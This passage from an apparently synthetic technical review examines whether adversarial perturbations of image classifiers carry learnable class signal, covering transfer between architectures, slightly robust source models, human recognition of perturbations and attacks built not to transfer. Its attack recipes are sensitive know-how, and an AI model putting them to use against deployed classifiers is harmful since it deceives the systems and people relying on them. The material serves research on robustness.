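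The reply seems right about what the CIFAR-10 scores show. Wallace's result is also less damaging because the two experiments chose their labels differently. Wallace used the source model's own mistakes as labels, so each image already contained whatever had prompted the mistake. Ilyas and colleagues chose labels either at random or by a fixed shift from the original class. Without the perturbations, a new model would learn nothing from the random version and the wrong rule from the fixed-shift version.

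But Wallace was right that the new model learns about the data only through the source model. In one of Wallace's smaller examples, a small network memorised 32 points in a square, each with a random label. A second network, trained on the first one's adversarial examples, then labelled 23 of the 32 original points correctly. Random labels have no pattern that could generalise, so the second network could only have learned about the first network. This is why the relabelled-training test has to use new test images.

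### Does the definition of a non-robust feature matter?

Nakkiran's second reason for calling the formal definition vacuous is that every robust feature has a non-robust partner that agrees with it on all real data. One way to build such a partner is to copy the robust feature on every image that could occur in the data and reverse its sign on every other image. The partner is just as useful as the original. But a tiny perturbation will usually produce an image that would never occur naturally, and on that image the partner has the opposite sign from the original. Whether a model is using the robust feature or its partner therefore depends on how the model behaves away from the data, even though the definition was supposed to describe the data alone.

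Engstrom and colleagues said they designed the definition to describe and predict their experiments, and that a more precise one was important future work. The fixed-shift score of 43.7% is hard to explain if the source model relied only on features like Goh's blends or Nakkiran's partner features. If the source relied on a blend, PGD would change only the fragile, useless part. The robust part would still indicate the original class, so the new model would associate it with the wrong label and fail on the test set. The same reasoning applies to Nakkiran's partner features, since a perturbation could reverse one without adding anything that resembles the target class.

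Nakkiran's point still partly applies when we rely on the test instead of the definition, because what a new model can learn depends on the kind of model. One architecture might benefit from a pattern that another can't detect.

Some later theory specifies the features in advance instead of using the general definition. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024), each artificial image consists of patches, and the mathematical model of the data defines which patterns are robust. This makes it possible to prove that a network relying on the non-robust patterns does well on clean data and badly on perturbed data. However, the approach requires someone to decide what the features are, and nobody knows how to do that for photographs.

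### Why learning from perturbations works in simple networks

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) were the first to prove that a network can learn this way, in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*. They assumed two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a network with one hidden layer that trains for an unlimited time. They also assumed that the training images are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is close to zero compared with their lengths.

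Under these assumptions, an earlier theorem shows that the network's decision depends only on the sign of a simple score. For a test image z, the score is

s(z) = Σ λₙ yₙ (xₙ·z)

where xₙ and yₙ are the training images and their labels, and every λₙ is a positive weight. The network in effect compares z with each training image and adds up the votes. The score is linear in z, so the best perturbation towards a new label t points along a single vector:

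v = Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ, perturbation = t · ε · v / ‖v‖

This vector is a weighted sum of all the training images, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other, so a perturbation that looks like noise contains information about the whole training set.

Kumano and colleagues showed that when a new network is trained on the perturbed images with their new labels, its decision depends on the sum of two terms. The image term is a weighted average of tₙ(xₙ·z) and comes from the wrongly labelled images themselves. The perturbation term, ε · s(z) / ‖v‖, comes from the perturbations and always has the same sign as the source's score. If the labels are random, the contributions to the image term tend to cancel, while those to the perturbation term all add up. With enough data, the perturbation term outweighs the image term for most test images, so the new network classifies them as the source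 does. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

These assumptions are restrictive. The training images stay nearly orthogonal only if the permitted perturbation shrinks as the training set grows, to sizes well below those used in practice. The agreement result also requires random labels. The theory is weakest for the fixed shift, which is the version of the test that provides the best evidence. For its two-class form, where labels are always flipped, Kumano and colleagues also had to assume that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features.

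Their second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), removes most of these conditions. It allows any data distribution, any training time, any perturbation size and an ordinary one-step gradient attack. But it requires a very wide hidden layer, whose width grows at least as fast as the square of the input dimension d. In a network this wide, each weight barely changes during training, which makes the mathematics tractable.

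The perturbation again turns out to be a weighted sum of training images, plus a remainder. Images similar to the one under attack now get more weight. The sum grows with the training time and with √d, while the remainder stays about the same size, so perturbations reflect the training data more faithfully in higher dimensions. Kumano and colleagues then proved that the new network and the source will very probably agree on a test input if it meets three conditions:

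- a simplified version of the source's score is far enough from zero;
- a simplified version of the new network's score is also far enough from zero;
- the two simplified scores have the same sign.

A higher input dimension d always makes the two distance conditions easier to meet if the perturbation size grows with √d. Larger perturbations, more samples and longer training also help, but only up to a point. The sign condition is easiest to meet when the test input consistently resembles the training images of one class and barely resembles those of the other.

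Both papers present these results as support for the view that perturbations contain class features. The theorems show only that the new network agrees with the source, which may still be wrong about new data. One experiment in the first paper is a larger version of Wallace's 32-point example. Its "images" and labels were both random, so there was nothing to generalise. A network trained on perturbed noise still gave the original points their original labels 99% of the time when the inputs had 10,000 dimensions.

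In the wide-network result, the main part of the perturbation for the simplest loss function depends on the training data and not on the network's random starting weights. Two wide networks trained on the same data should therefore have nearly the same perturbations. These should transfer between the networks whether the labels were real or random, so in this setting at least, transfer doesn't guarantee generalisable signal.

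It isn't clear how much of this applies to the networks in the experiments. Kumano and colleagues point out that those networks are deep and not especially wide, and that they probably learn higher-level patterns than sums of training images.

### A Gaussian case where wrong-looking data is harmless

An even simpler setting shows why proofs of this kind need careful reading. Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, studied a linear classifier on two overlapping clouds of points, centred on +μ and −μ in every coordinate. Any classifier with a positive weight on each coordinate does well on this task. Hayes used adversarial training with perturbations larger than μ, so the average training point ended up on the wrong side and almost the whole training set would look mislabelled to an observer.

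The classifier still reached perfect test accuracy in 100 dimensions, even with perturbations four times as large as μ. This is because the average training step raises a negative weight by an amount proportional to μ + ε, but lowers a positive weight by an amount proportional to only ε − μ. In Hayes's worked example, with μ = 1, ε = 1.5 and a learning rate of ½, the weight rises by 1.25 and then falls in steps of 0.25. It is positive after five steps out of every six, so training that stops at a random moment will probably leave it with the right sign.

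This differs from the relabelled-training test because the labels never change and the attacker recomputes the perturbations after every step. The recomputing is essential because if Hayes had perturbed the points once, against a good classifier, and then trained a new model on them, the new model would have learned the reverse of the correct rule. The classifier succeeds because the task is easy and the steps are uneven, so its success doesn't show whether the perturbations carry signal.

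The effect also disappeared on real images. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbations never did better than guessing, whether the perturbations were limited to about half the pixel range or could span all of it. Hayes concluded that theoretical results from simple data may not carry over to realistic data, and this caution also applies to the proofs by Kumano and colleagues.

### What the score mixes together

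The test score depends on how much signal the perturbations contain, but also on how easily a model can learn that signal, how many perturbations there are, how varied they are, and how the new model is trained. A score of 60% therefore doesn't necessarily mean twice as much signal as a score of 30%.

The influence of ease of learning is clearest in the fixed-shift version, where the perturbations compete with the visible content. Nakkiran repeated that version on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, ten PGD steps and larger perturbations:

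| Perturbations | Correct class | Shifted class |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran, ℓ2, ε = 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, robust source, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 5.8% | 65.5% |

Nakkiran's ℓ2 limit was five times as large, but the score was about ten points lower. The settings also differed in other ways, so the size of the perturbations may not be the cause. With the ℓ∞ attack, the new model followed the visible content more often than the perturbations. The perturbations still carried signal, because only about 7% of all answers would have been correct if those other than the shifted class had been spread evenly over the remaining nine classes. A model that learns only from the visible content should score close to zero in the fixed-shift version, so 10% is the wrong baseline for it.

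The score also depends on the images to which the perturbations are added. Kumano and colleagues added ℓ2 perturbations to natural CIFAR-10 images with random wrong labels, and a new model trained on them scored 77.1%. When they added such perturbations to random noise instead, the score was 10.2%, no better than guessing. They suggested that noise differs too much from photographs for the new model to extract features that work on both. On MNIST, the score was 27.9% with perturbed noise and 92.9% with perturbed digits. A low score can therefore mean that the new model failed to learn a signal that was present in the perturbations.

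The variety of patterns across perturbations is harder to assess. In the orthogonal-data theory, every perturbation towards a given label is the same vector, so one pattern per class is enough. A deep network's perturbations differ from image to image, and 50,000 of them may expose a new model to many more useful patterns than one could. When the test uses universal perturbations, a new model can fit its training set by recognising one fixed pattern for each class, so a low score might mean that each pattern contains little signal, or only that there are few patterns to learn from.

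The number of examples can change the score even when the source and the attack stay the same. In Kumano and colleagues' artificial task with 10,000 dimensions, accuracy rose from 52% with one perturbed noise sample to 65% with 100 and 99% with 10,000. If an experiment discards images on which the attack failed, a weaker attack leaves a smaller training set and may score lower for that reason alone.

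Training settings are the most awkward factor because there is no good way to choose them. Developers normally hold back some of the training data and pick the settings that work best on it. Here the held-back images would have the new labels too, and as Ilyas and colleagues pointed out, accuracy on them doesn't predict accuracy on the real task. They therefore reported the score at the end of training, not the best score along the way. They also used different settings for their two CIFAR-10 versions, which may explain part of the 20-point gap between them. The random version had a learning rate of 0.01 and added randomly altered copies of the images, while the fixed-shift version had a rate of 0.1 and no such copies.

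The random score seems more sensitive to the experimental setup than the fixed-shift score. Kumano and colleagues used a different architecture and drew random labels only from the nine wrong classes, which should have made the task slightly harder. Their random score was 77.1%, about 14 points higher than that of Ilyas and colleagues, but their fixed-shift score of 42.8% was almost the same as the original 43.7%. A comparison of perturbations that transfer well with ones that transfer badly therefore needs the same images, labels, size limit, number of examples and training settings for both, and enough repeated runs to show how much the score varies by chance.

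## Do perturbations that transfer more also carry more signal?

Researchers who expect transfer and signal to go together usually rely on the shared-features argument of Ilyas and colleagues. They argue that separately trained models learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features fools all of the models. The relabelled-training scores show that models learn useful non-robust features, but different models may not learn the same ones. Photographs may contain many more of these features than a model needs, so two models could share few of them. A feature that only one model uses would be like coordinate 2 in the four-coordinate example, which carries signal but doesn't transfer to model B. Ilyas and colleagues wrote only that transfer "can arise from" non-robust features, and accepted that adversarial perturbations may have other causes.

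### Five architectures and one set of perturbations

If the argument is right, an architecture that learns a lot from one model's perturbations should also be easy to fool with them. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-shift training set they had made with ResNet-50. They scored each new model on ordinary test images and measured how often ResNet-50's perturbations fooled a normally trained model of the same architecture.

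Architectures that learned more from the perturbations were also easier to fool with transferred attacks. Ilyas and colleagues plotted this result for five architectures, with VGG well behind the other four. At Nakkiran's suggestion, they repeated the comparison with targeted attacks, counting a success only when the model predicted the target class, and found the same relationship. This check is useful because a fragile model might mislabel almost any disturbed image but would seldom pick the particular wrong class an attack targets.

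Five points can't show how strong the relationship is. A perfect match in order would be unlikely to be luck, because five architectures would fall in the same order on two unrelated measures only about once in 120 tries. But an observed correlation of 0.9 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.99. One distant point can also create most of a correlation. For example, four points at the corners of a square have a correlation of zero, but adding a fifth point five side-lengths to the left of the square and five below it raises the correlation to 0.96. VGG may have had a similar effect here.

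The general quality of the architecture, rather than shared useful features, could also drive both measures, since a better architecture should learn more from any training set. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the ResNets in *TREND* (2020), a paper on combining models for robustness, reached 93% to 95% accuracy and the VGG models 89% to 91%. The gap could be wider when the useful patterns are as faint as a perturbation. But quality alone explains only the learning scores, unless better architectures are also easier to fool. They might be if their extra accuracy comes from non-robust features, but then the shared-features argument would be right.

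Similarity to ResNet-50 is a more serious alternative explanation. Su and colleagues found that perturbations transfer much better within a family of architectures than between families. An architecture built like ResNet-50 may easily learn the same useful patterns, raising its test score, and may also be sensitive to the same useless ones, making it easy to fool. The two measures would then rise together even if the architecture learned from patterns like coordinate 1 and was fooled by patterns like coordinate 3.

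Repeating the experiment with VGG as the source would partly separate these explanations. If general quality matters more, the architectures should keep roughly the same order. If similarity or shared features matter more, architectures related to VGG should move to the top.

The experiment also compares models, not perturbations, because all five architectures learned from the same images. It suggests that models more easily fooled by a set of perturbations can also learn more from it. It doesn't show that a new model would learn more from perturbations that transferred better. Testing that requires different sets of perturbations, for example ones made with different source models.

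### Slightly robust source models

The choice of source has a large effect on targeted transfer. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, computed perturbations on several ResNet-50 models that differed only in their adversarial training. Each had trained against ℓ2 perturbations up to a certain size, from 0 (ordinary training) to 5. The attack used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, and gave each photograph a different random target class. It ran for 300 steps under an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. These are the shares of images that the target models assigned to the target class, when the attack worked by raising that class's raw score:

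| Size in source's training | VGG-16 | Xception | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 40.0% | 45.9% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 77.2% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 56.1% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The first three targets are convolutional networks. ViT is a vision transformer, and CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions. Perturbations transferred better to all of them when the source was slightly robust. Transfer to the convolutional networks was highest when the source was trained at about 0.1, and transfer to the two transformers was highest when the source was more robust than that. Beyond these levels, more robustness reduced transfer.

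The best amount of robustness also depended on the attack. With the more common cross-entropy loss, attacks on VGG-16 succeeded 9.6% of the time when made with the ordinary source model, 59.4% with the source trained at 0.1, and 69.3% with the source trained at 1.

To find out why, Springer and colleagues looked at the penultimate layer, whose outputs a network combines to produce a label. They perturbed one image until its outputs in the source's penultimate layer resembled those of a second image, then checked whether the two images also produced similar patterns of outputs in a target model. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity in VGG-16 was 0.33 with the ordinary source, 0.53 with the source trained at 0.1 and 0.33 with the one trained at 5. In ViT, the corresponding averages were 0.07, 0.21 and 0.09.

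Springer and colleagues concluded that ordinary networks may have few features in common, and that perturbations transfer between them through a slight overlap or a few very vulnerable features. If so, the shared-features argument is too strong. But low similarity may also mean that the attack overfitted to its source network. Many different perturbations can produce nearly the same outputs in an ordinary network, and the attack may find one that works only on that network, even if another would have worked on both.

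The four-coordinate example shows how making the source slightly robust could change signal and transfer separately. Suppose coordinates 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.3 with the label in the training sample, and coordinates 3 and 4 have a chance correlation of 0.1. Adversarial training keeps a coordinate only if its correlation exceeds the largest change the attacker can make to that coordinate. Training against changes of 0.2 therefore removes coordinates 3 and 4 from the source, while training against changes of 0.5 removes all four.

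An attack on the ordinary source with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 moves all four coordinates by 0.25. The same attack on the slightly robust source moves coordinates 1 and 2 by 0.35 each and doesn't move the others, so the whole perturbation is useful. For a target that relies on coordinates 1 and 2, the total push rises from 0.5 to 0.71. For model B, which relies on coordinates 1 and 3, it falls from 0.5 to 0.35. The perturbation from the slightly robust source therefore carries more signal, but it transfers better only to the first target.

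In Springer and colleagues' experiments, using a slightly robust source model improved transfer to every target model. We would expect this if slight robustness removes useless patterns first and ordinary models share few of those patterns. But Springer and colleagues measured only transfer, so their results don't show whether the perturbations also carried more signal.

### Small patterns inside large ones

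Different models could rely on different useful patterns because each visible object contains many of them. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed that many non-robust features respond to small parts of something visible, such as the texture of a dog's nose. A perturbation too small to remove the dog can still alter this texture. They called such features entangled with robust ones, unlike features that respond to unrelated oddities of the dataset.

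They tested this by training models on perturbed images with the wrong labels, then scoring them on images rebuilt to contain only features that a robust model uses. They made each rebuilt image by altering a random test image until its outputs in the robust model's penultimate layer matched those of a second image, then gave it the second image's label. A model that had learned only unrelated oddities should do no better than guessing on these images.

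| New model's training labels | Ordinary test images | Rebuilt images | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, consistently swapped | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% | 10% |
| ImageNet-9, random | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet-9, consistently swapped | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% | 11.1% |

ImageNet-9 is a low-resolution version of the nine-class set that Ilyas and colleagues used. The ranges cover rebuilt images from four robust models of different strengths. The rows with swapped labels are the better evidence, because robust features would lower those scores. The margin over guessing is only one to four points on CIFAR-10 and over ten points on ImageNet-9, although a bias towards a large class could account for some of the ImageNet-9 margin if the classes are unequal in size.

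The results support some entanglement, but they don't show that most non-robust features are entangled. The score of 21.9% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images is about half the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues got with shifted labels, so the test is less stable than the close match between their result and that of Kumano and colleagues suggests.

Entanglement would help explain why useful patterns don't always transfer. One ordinary model might recognise dogs partly by the texture of the nose, and another by the texture of the fur. A perturbation that altered only the nose would carry signal about dogs but might not fool the second model. Springer and colleagues suggested that robust features are more universal, meaning more models share them.

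Their main evidence is that an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labelled 79.9% of images rebuilt from a slightly robust model, but only 58.3% of those rebuilt from another ordinary ResNet-50. This comparison is unfair to the ordinary source model. Its outputs are easy to change, so its rebuilt images still look much like the random images they started from, which usually show something else. The second network gave the intended label 58.3% of the time despite that visible content, which suggests that two ordinary networks share quite a lot.

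Springer and colleagues also attacked ordinary CIFAR-10 models of several architectures from ResNet-50 sources, using PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 2. Targeted attacks from an ordinary source mostly failed, while attacks from a source trained against perturbations of about 1/16 succeeded far more often. Training the source this way improved untargeted attacks only slightly.

### Does the advantage hold for untargeted attacks?

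Later work also found that adversarial training of the source model gives untargeted attacks a smaller and less consistent advantage. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), it raised the transfer rate to VGG-16 from 71.4% to 82.7% at a perturbation size of 8/255. The rate to DenseNet-121 barely changed at that size, and fell from 70.7% to 65.3% at 4/255. Other changes to training can reduce transfer. Label smoothing, which trains a model to be less certain of every label, lowered the rate to ResNet-50 from 79.9% to 50.7% at 8/255.

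The largest recent comparison is *Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025. For the transfer test, its authors chose four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. They made untargeted perturbations of 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a limit of 16/255 and measured the targets' remaining accuracy, so a lower figure means more transfer:

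| Source | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarially trained sources were better against both groups, by only about six points against ordinary targets but by 35 points against adversarially trained ones. This suggests that robust models share sensitivities of their own. The two columns are not directly comparable, because the scores include mistakes the targets would make on unaltered images, and the study's 36 adversarially trained models labelled only 50% to 72% of those images correctly.

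The small advantage against ordinary targets is compatible with the large gains in Springer and colleagues' work, which were for targeted attacks. The source models here may also have been too robust to be the best choice. They were trained against changes of up to 2/255 in every pixel value. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, such a change can have an ℓ2 size of about 3, well above the ℓ2 training limits that worked best in Springer and colleagues' experiments. But robustness to changes limited per pixel isn't interchangeable with robustness to changes limited in ℓ2 size, so excess robustness is only a possible explanation.

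*Defense That Attacks* argued that adversarial training makes models attend to meaningful parts of an object, which other models also use. As evidence, it showed maps of the pixels that most influenced each model. For an adversarially trained DenseNet-121, the map of an ostrich highlighted the head, body and legs, while for the ordinary version it highlighted feather texture and background. A few maps can illustrate this idea but aren't enough to establish it. Perturbations also transferred well between some closely related ordinary models, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201.

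### Do robust sources produce more signal?

In the control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, a new model learned far less when the perturbations came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than when they came from an ordinary one. Together with the transfer results, this could suggest that perturbations from robust models transfer better but carry less signal.

The experiments are too different to support that conclusion. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained the robust source against perturbations of up to 0.5 and attacked it with the same limit, so most attacks failed to change its prediction. Springer and colleagues trained their best source against much smaller perturbations, of about 1/16, and attacked it with much larger ones, of up to 2.

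A fair test would use relabelled training sets made from several source models, ranging from ordinary to slightly robust, and keep the images, perturbation size and success rate on the source model the same. It would need shifted labels, because a more robust source model is likely to cause more robust feature leakage.

### Can people recognise transferable perturbations?

If transferable perturbations work by adding real features of the target class, people might respond to those features too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this with 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They computed targeted perturbations on ten ImageNet models at once, after adding blur to imitate the eye's lower resolution away from the centre of vision. On two models outside this group, the attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

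Each image appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns. The viewer then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. In one condition neither answer was right, as when the image was an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog". If the perturbation had no effect, viewers would choose its target class half the time. They chose it significantly more often for all three pairs of classes (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbage).

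In the other conditions, the correct answer was available. Perturbations towards the wrong answer lowered people's accuracy, but any disturbance might do that by making the image less clear. Elsayed and colleagues therefore added the same perturbations upside down as a control. The inverted perturbations changed the two held-out models' predictions on fewer than 1.5% of images. Compared with this control, the upright version led to worse performance in 22 of 35 viewers for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. The average difference was clear for the first and last pairs and borderline for spiders and snakes.

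These results show that the perturbations influenced people in the intended direction, but the conditions favoured finding an effect. The perturbations were large enough for viewers to see, with a size limit of 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 40 when neither answer was right. People with unlimited time generally still named the original object.

The main experiment also didn't compare perturbations that transferred well with ones that transferred badly. Elsayed and colleagues looked at this informally with a single cat photograph, and the perturbed cat looked less like a dog as they reduced the number of source models from ten to one. They had chosen that photograph because the cat already looked somewhat like a dog, so the result is weak evidence about perturbations in general.

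*Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022) later made a more direct comparison. For each photograph, they computed untargeted perturbations on 270 models, using ten noisy copies per model, and averaged all 2,700 results. They compared these averages with perturbations from one ResNet-50, setting every pixel change to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the most common of their three attacks, models outside the source group averaged 63.3% accuracy on images with single-model perturbations and 13.2% on images with averaged ones. Averaging therefore greatly increased transfer without making the perturbation larger.

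Averaging also made the perturbations recognisable. Menn and colleagues showed 12 people the averaged perturbations without the photographs, after reversing their sign and adjusting their contrast. The viewers chose the right label from 20 classes 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. VGG-16, which was not among the source models, labelled 56% of the averaged perturbations correctly but only 5.5% of the single-model ones.

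However, the object people recognised was already in the photograph. The attack had subtracted some of its identifying features, leaving a kind of negative, which is why Menn and colleagues reversed the sign. In targeted attacks, they sometimes saw features of the target class, such as orange fur and stripes when the image was a Siamese cat and the target was a tiger. These features were harder to see when the two classes looked very different. They suggested that each model might add different features of the target class, which would cancel out in the average.

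Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues observed in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) that strongly transferring images often contain some visible features, which may partly explain why they transfer.

### Recognisable content is not the same as signal

A person's ability to recognise something in a perturbation doesn't measure what a new model could learn from it. People may need only an outline because they already know a lot about what they're looking at, while a new model starts with no knowledge of the classes and has to find patterns that hold across thousands of perturbed images and also help on ordinary ones.

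People may also recognise content in a perturbation that doesn't help in the relabelled-training test. A perturbation could make a model classify a dog photograph as a frog mainly by weakening the dog's features. A person might recognise a negative of the dog in that perturbation, but a new model couldn't learn from it what a frog looks like. A good score depends on the perturbations also containing patterns that help with the target class.

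Perturbations that look like noise can still carry a lot of signal. Ilyas and colleagues made perturbations with a single source model, without the averaging that made Menn and colleagues' perturbations recognisable, and new models trained on the perturbed images still learned to classify ordinary photographs. Each perturbation may contain only a faint part of the useful pattern, but training combines information from 50,000 of them. Universal perturbations can look like their target class, yet Park and colleagues found that new models learn less from them than from standard perturbations.

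## What is left when a perturbation is built not to transfer?

The five-architecture experiment compared models that had all learned from the same perturbations. Nakkiran instead compared two sets of perturbations made on the same source model, under the same size limit and with nearly equal success at fooling that model. One set came from ordinary PGD, and Nakkiran designed the other not to fool other models.

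### A loss with two terms

The source model f was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starting weights. Ordinary targeted PGD lowers L(f, x, t), which is the source's loss on the target class t. Nakkiran's attack lowers

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where y is the image's correct class. The first term is low when the source answers t, and the second is low when the ten other models still answer y. Each step follows the gradient of the whole sum, and the rest of the procedure is the same as in PGD.

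Suppose the attack is meant to make the source classify a photograph of a dog as a plane. Photographs of planes usually have blue backgrounds, so making the dog photograph bluer lowers the source's loss on "plane". But it probably also lowers the ten other models' confidence in "dog", which raises the second term. A change that affects only the source doesn't raise that term, so the attack favours such changes.

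Nakkiran tested transfer on a freshly trained ResNet-18 and counted a success only if that model predicted the target class. Nakkiran used the fixed-shift version for the relabelled-training test. The last two columns show how often the new model predicted the correct class and how often it predicted the shifted class on ordinary test images.

| Perturbations | Fooled source | Transferred | Correct class | Shifted class |
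|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| ℓ∞, new attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| ℓ2, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| ℓ2, new attack | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The low transfer rates are surprising because the attack had no access to the model used to measure them. Ten ResNet-18s were apparently enough to represent any other ResNet-18 trained on the same data. The source model also has many weaknesses that the other models don't share, since the attack's success rate fell by only about one percentage point when it avoided everything the other models respond to.

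The new model learned almost nothing about the real classes from these perturbations. In the ℓ∞ case, 24.1% of its answers were not the shifted class. An even spread over the nine remaining classes would give each 2.7%, and the correct class got 2.5%.

The perturbations still affected training. Without them, the fixed-shift set would be ordinary CIFAR-10 with the class names changed, and a new model should give the shifted class about 95% of the time. The actual figures were 75.9% and 70.8%. Something in them interfered with learning from the visible content, but the new model learned nothing useful from the perturbations, as we would expect from patterns like coordinate 4 in the four-coordinate example.

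### The reply

Nakkiran concluded that adversarial perturbations can exploit either useful features or "bugs" in a model, depending on how the attacker finds them. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and thought the experiment also strengthened the evidence for a link between transfer and signal. They added the new perturbations to their plot of five architectures and reported that the point "fits neatly onto the trendline".

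That fit is weak evidence because the five original points differ in architecture, while the new one differs in the perturbations, the source model and the attack settings. Like VGG's point, the new one is also far from the rest, with both measures close to zero.

Nakkiran's four sets make a better comparison, and they rank in the same order by transfer rate and by correct answers. Perturbation size could explain the difference between the two PGD sets, because the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 size of at most about 1.7, while the ℓ2 attack allowed 2.5. That leaves two fair comparisons, one under each size limit, and in both the perturbations that transferred less also led to fewer correct answers.

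Nakkiran described the useful content of ordinary PGD perturbations as leakage, meaning that the gradient picks up some features of the target class along with directions unrelated to the data. Engstrom and colleagues objected that if the leakage were small, a new model would mostly follow the visible content, whereas theirs had mostly followed the perturbations. This argument depends on the attack settings, since Nakkiran's ℓ∞ perturbations gave the opposite result.

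### Did the attack remove signal or outweigh it?

The second term of the loss is low when the other models are confident in the correct class. The attack can lower this term by avoiding patterns of the target class, but also by adding patterns of the correct class that outweigh them.

In the four-coordinate example, suppose the attacker wants to fool model A, which relies on all four coordinates, but not model B, which relies only on 1 and 3. Lowering coordinates 2 and 4 by 0.5 each takes A's score from 0.4 to −0.6, which is wrong, and leaves B's at 0.2. If the attacker then raises coordinate 1 by 0.5, A's score rises to −0.1, which is still wrong, and B's rises to 0.7, making B more confident in the right answer.

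A new model trained with flipped labels would learn the right rule from coordinate 2, which the attack moved towards the new label, but the wrong rule from coordinate 1, which the attack moved further towards the old one. The new model could therefore do badly even though coordinate 2 still carried signal.

The fixed shift has the same problem, because the visible content already predicts the shifted label. Any extra evidence for the original class strengthens the same wrong rule. Nakkiran's scores of 2.5% and 2.8% could therefore mean either that the perturbations contained no signal about the target class, or that they contained some but stronger evidence for the original class outweighed it.

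Nakkiran mentioned another version of the attack that doesn't use the correct class. It subtracts the other models' average gradient for the target class from the source's gradient. This version worked well for small perturbations but was harder to optimise for large ones, and Nakkiran gave no results for it. It wouldn't be neutral either, because it could add patterns that count against the target class.

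Random labels are a better solution, because extra evidence for the original class then can't teach a consistent wrong rule. Crawford and colleagues ran this version in January 2026 as part of a replication on CIFAR-10. They attacked a ResNet-50 with essentially the same loss, using an ensemble of separately trained copies as the other models. These are the new models' scores on ordinary test images:

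| New labels | Ordinary PGD | Built not to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.0% | 11.3% |
| Shifted | 33.4% | 7.8% |

The drop from 62.0% to 11.3% is the clearest evidence that perturbations built this way carry almost no signal. Robust feature leakage usually inflates scores when labels are random, yet 11.3% is still close to the 10% expected from guessing.

These perturbations are also very fragile, which might have affected the test. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes to images with perturbations limited to 16/255. The source model still predicted the target class for 95.1% of the images with ordinary perturbations, but for only 3.9% of those with perturbations built not to transfer. It returned to the correct class for 85.7% of the images in this second group.

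The paper's main models were trained with the same kinds of random changes. If the new models were too, they rarely saw the perturbations in a form that would have fooled the source model, and the test could have missed a signal that depended on exact alignment. But it probably didn't miss much, because objects in ordinary photographs vary in position and colour by more than these changes do, so a pattern that a small crop destroys is unlikely to help classify them.

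### How often do ordinary attacks find such perturbations?

Crawford and colleagues also used their measuring tool on ordinary PGD perturbations. It compares the change in the separately trained copies' average output with the typical difference between unaltered images of the two classes involved. This table shows the share of successful perturbations for which the change was less than a tenth of that difference:

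| Size limit | Share with little effect on the copies |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

At 8/255, the size Nakkiran used for the ℓ∞ attacks, PGD almost never produces a perturbation that doesn't transfer to the copies unless the attacker adds a term to prevent transfer. Nakkiran's perturbations therefore show what is possible but are not typical of ordinary attacks of that size.

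Such perturbations seem common at smaller sizes, but the measure may overstate how common they are. A smaller change has less effect on any model's output, whatever its pattern. At 1/255, about two thirds of the attacks on the source model also failed, so the successful ones may mostly be on images it had nearly misclassified anyway.

Results from sharpness-aware minimisation are further evidence that the two kinds of weakness are separate. This training method looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It reduced the share at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But fooling the model through patterns that the copies also used still took a perturbation with an average ℓ2 size of 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised that size to 1.61. Sharpness-aware minimisation thus seems to remove many of the weaknesses that a model doesn't share with its copies, but leave its useful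 but fragile features unchanged.

### Black and white squares

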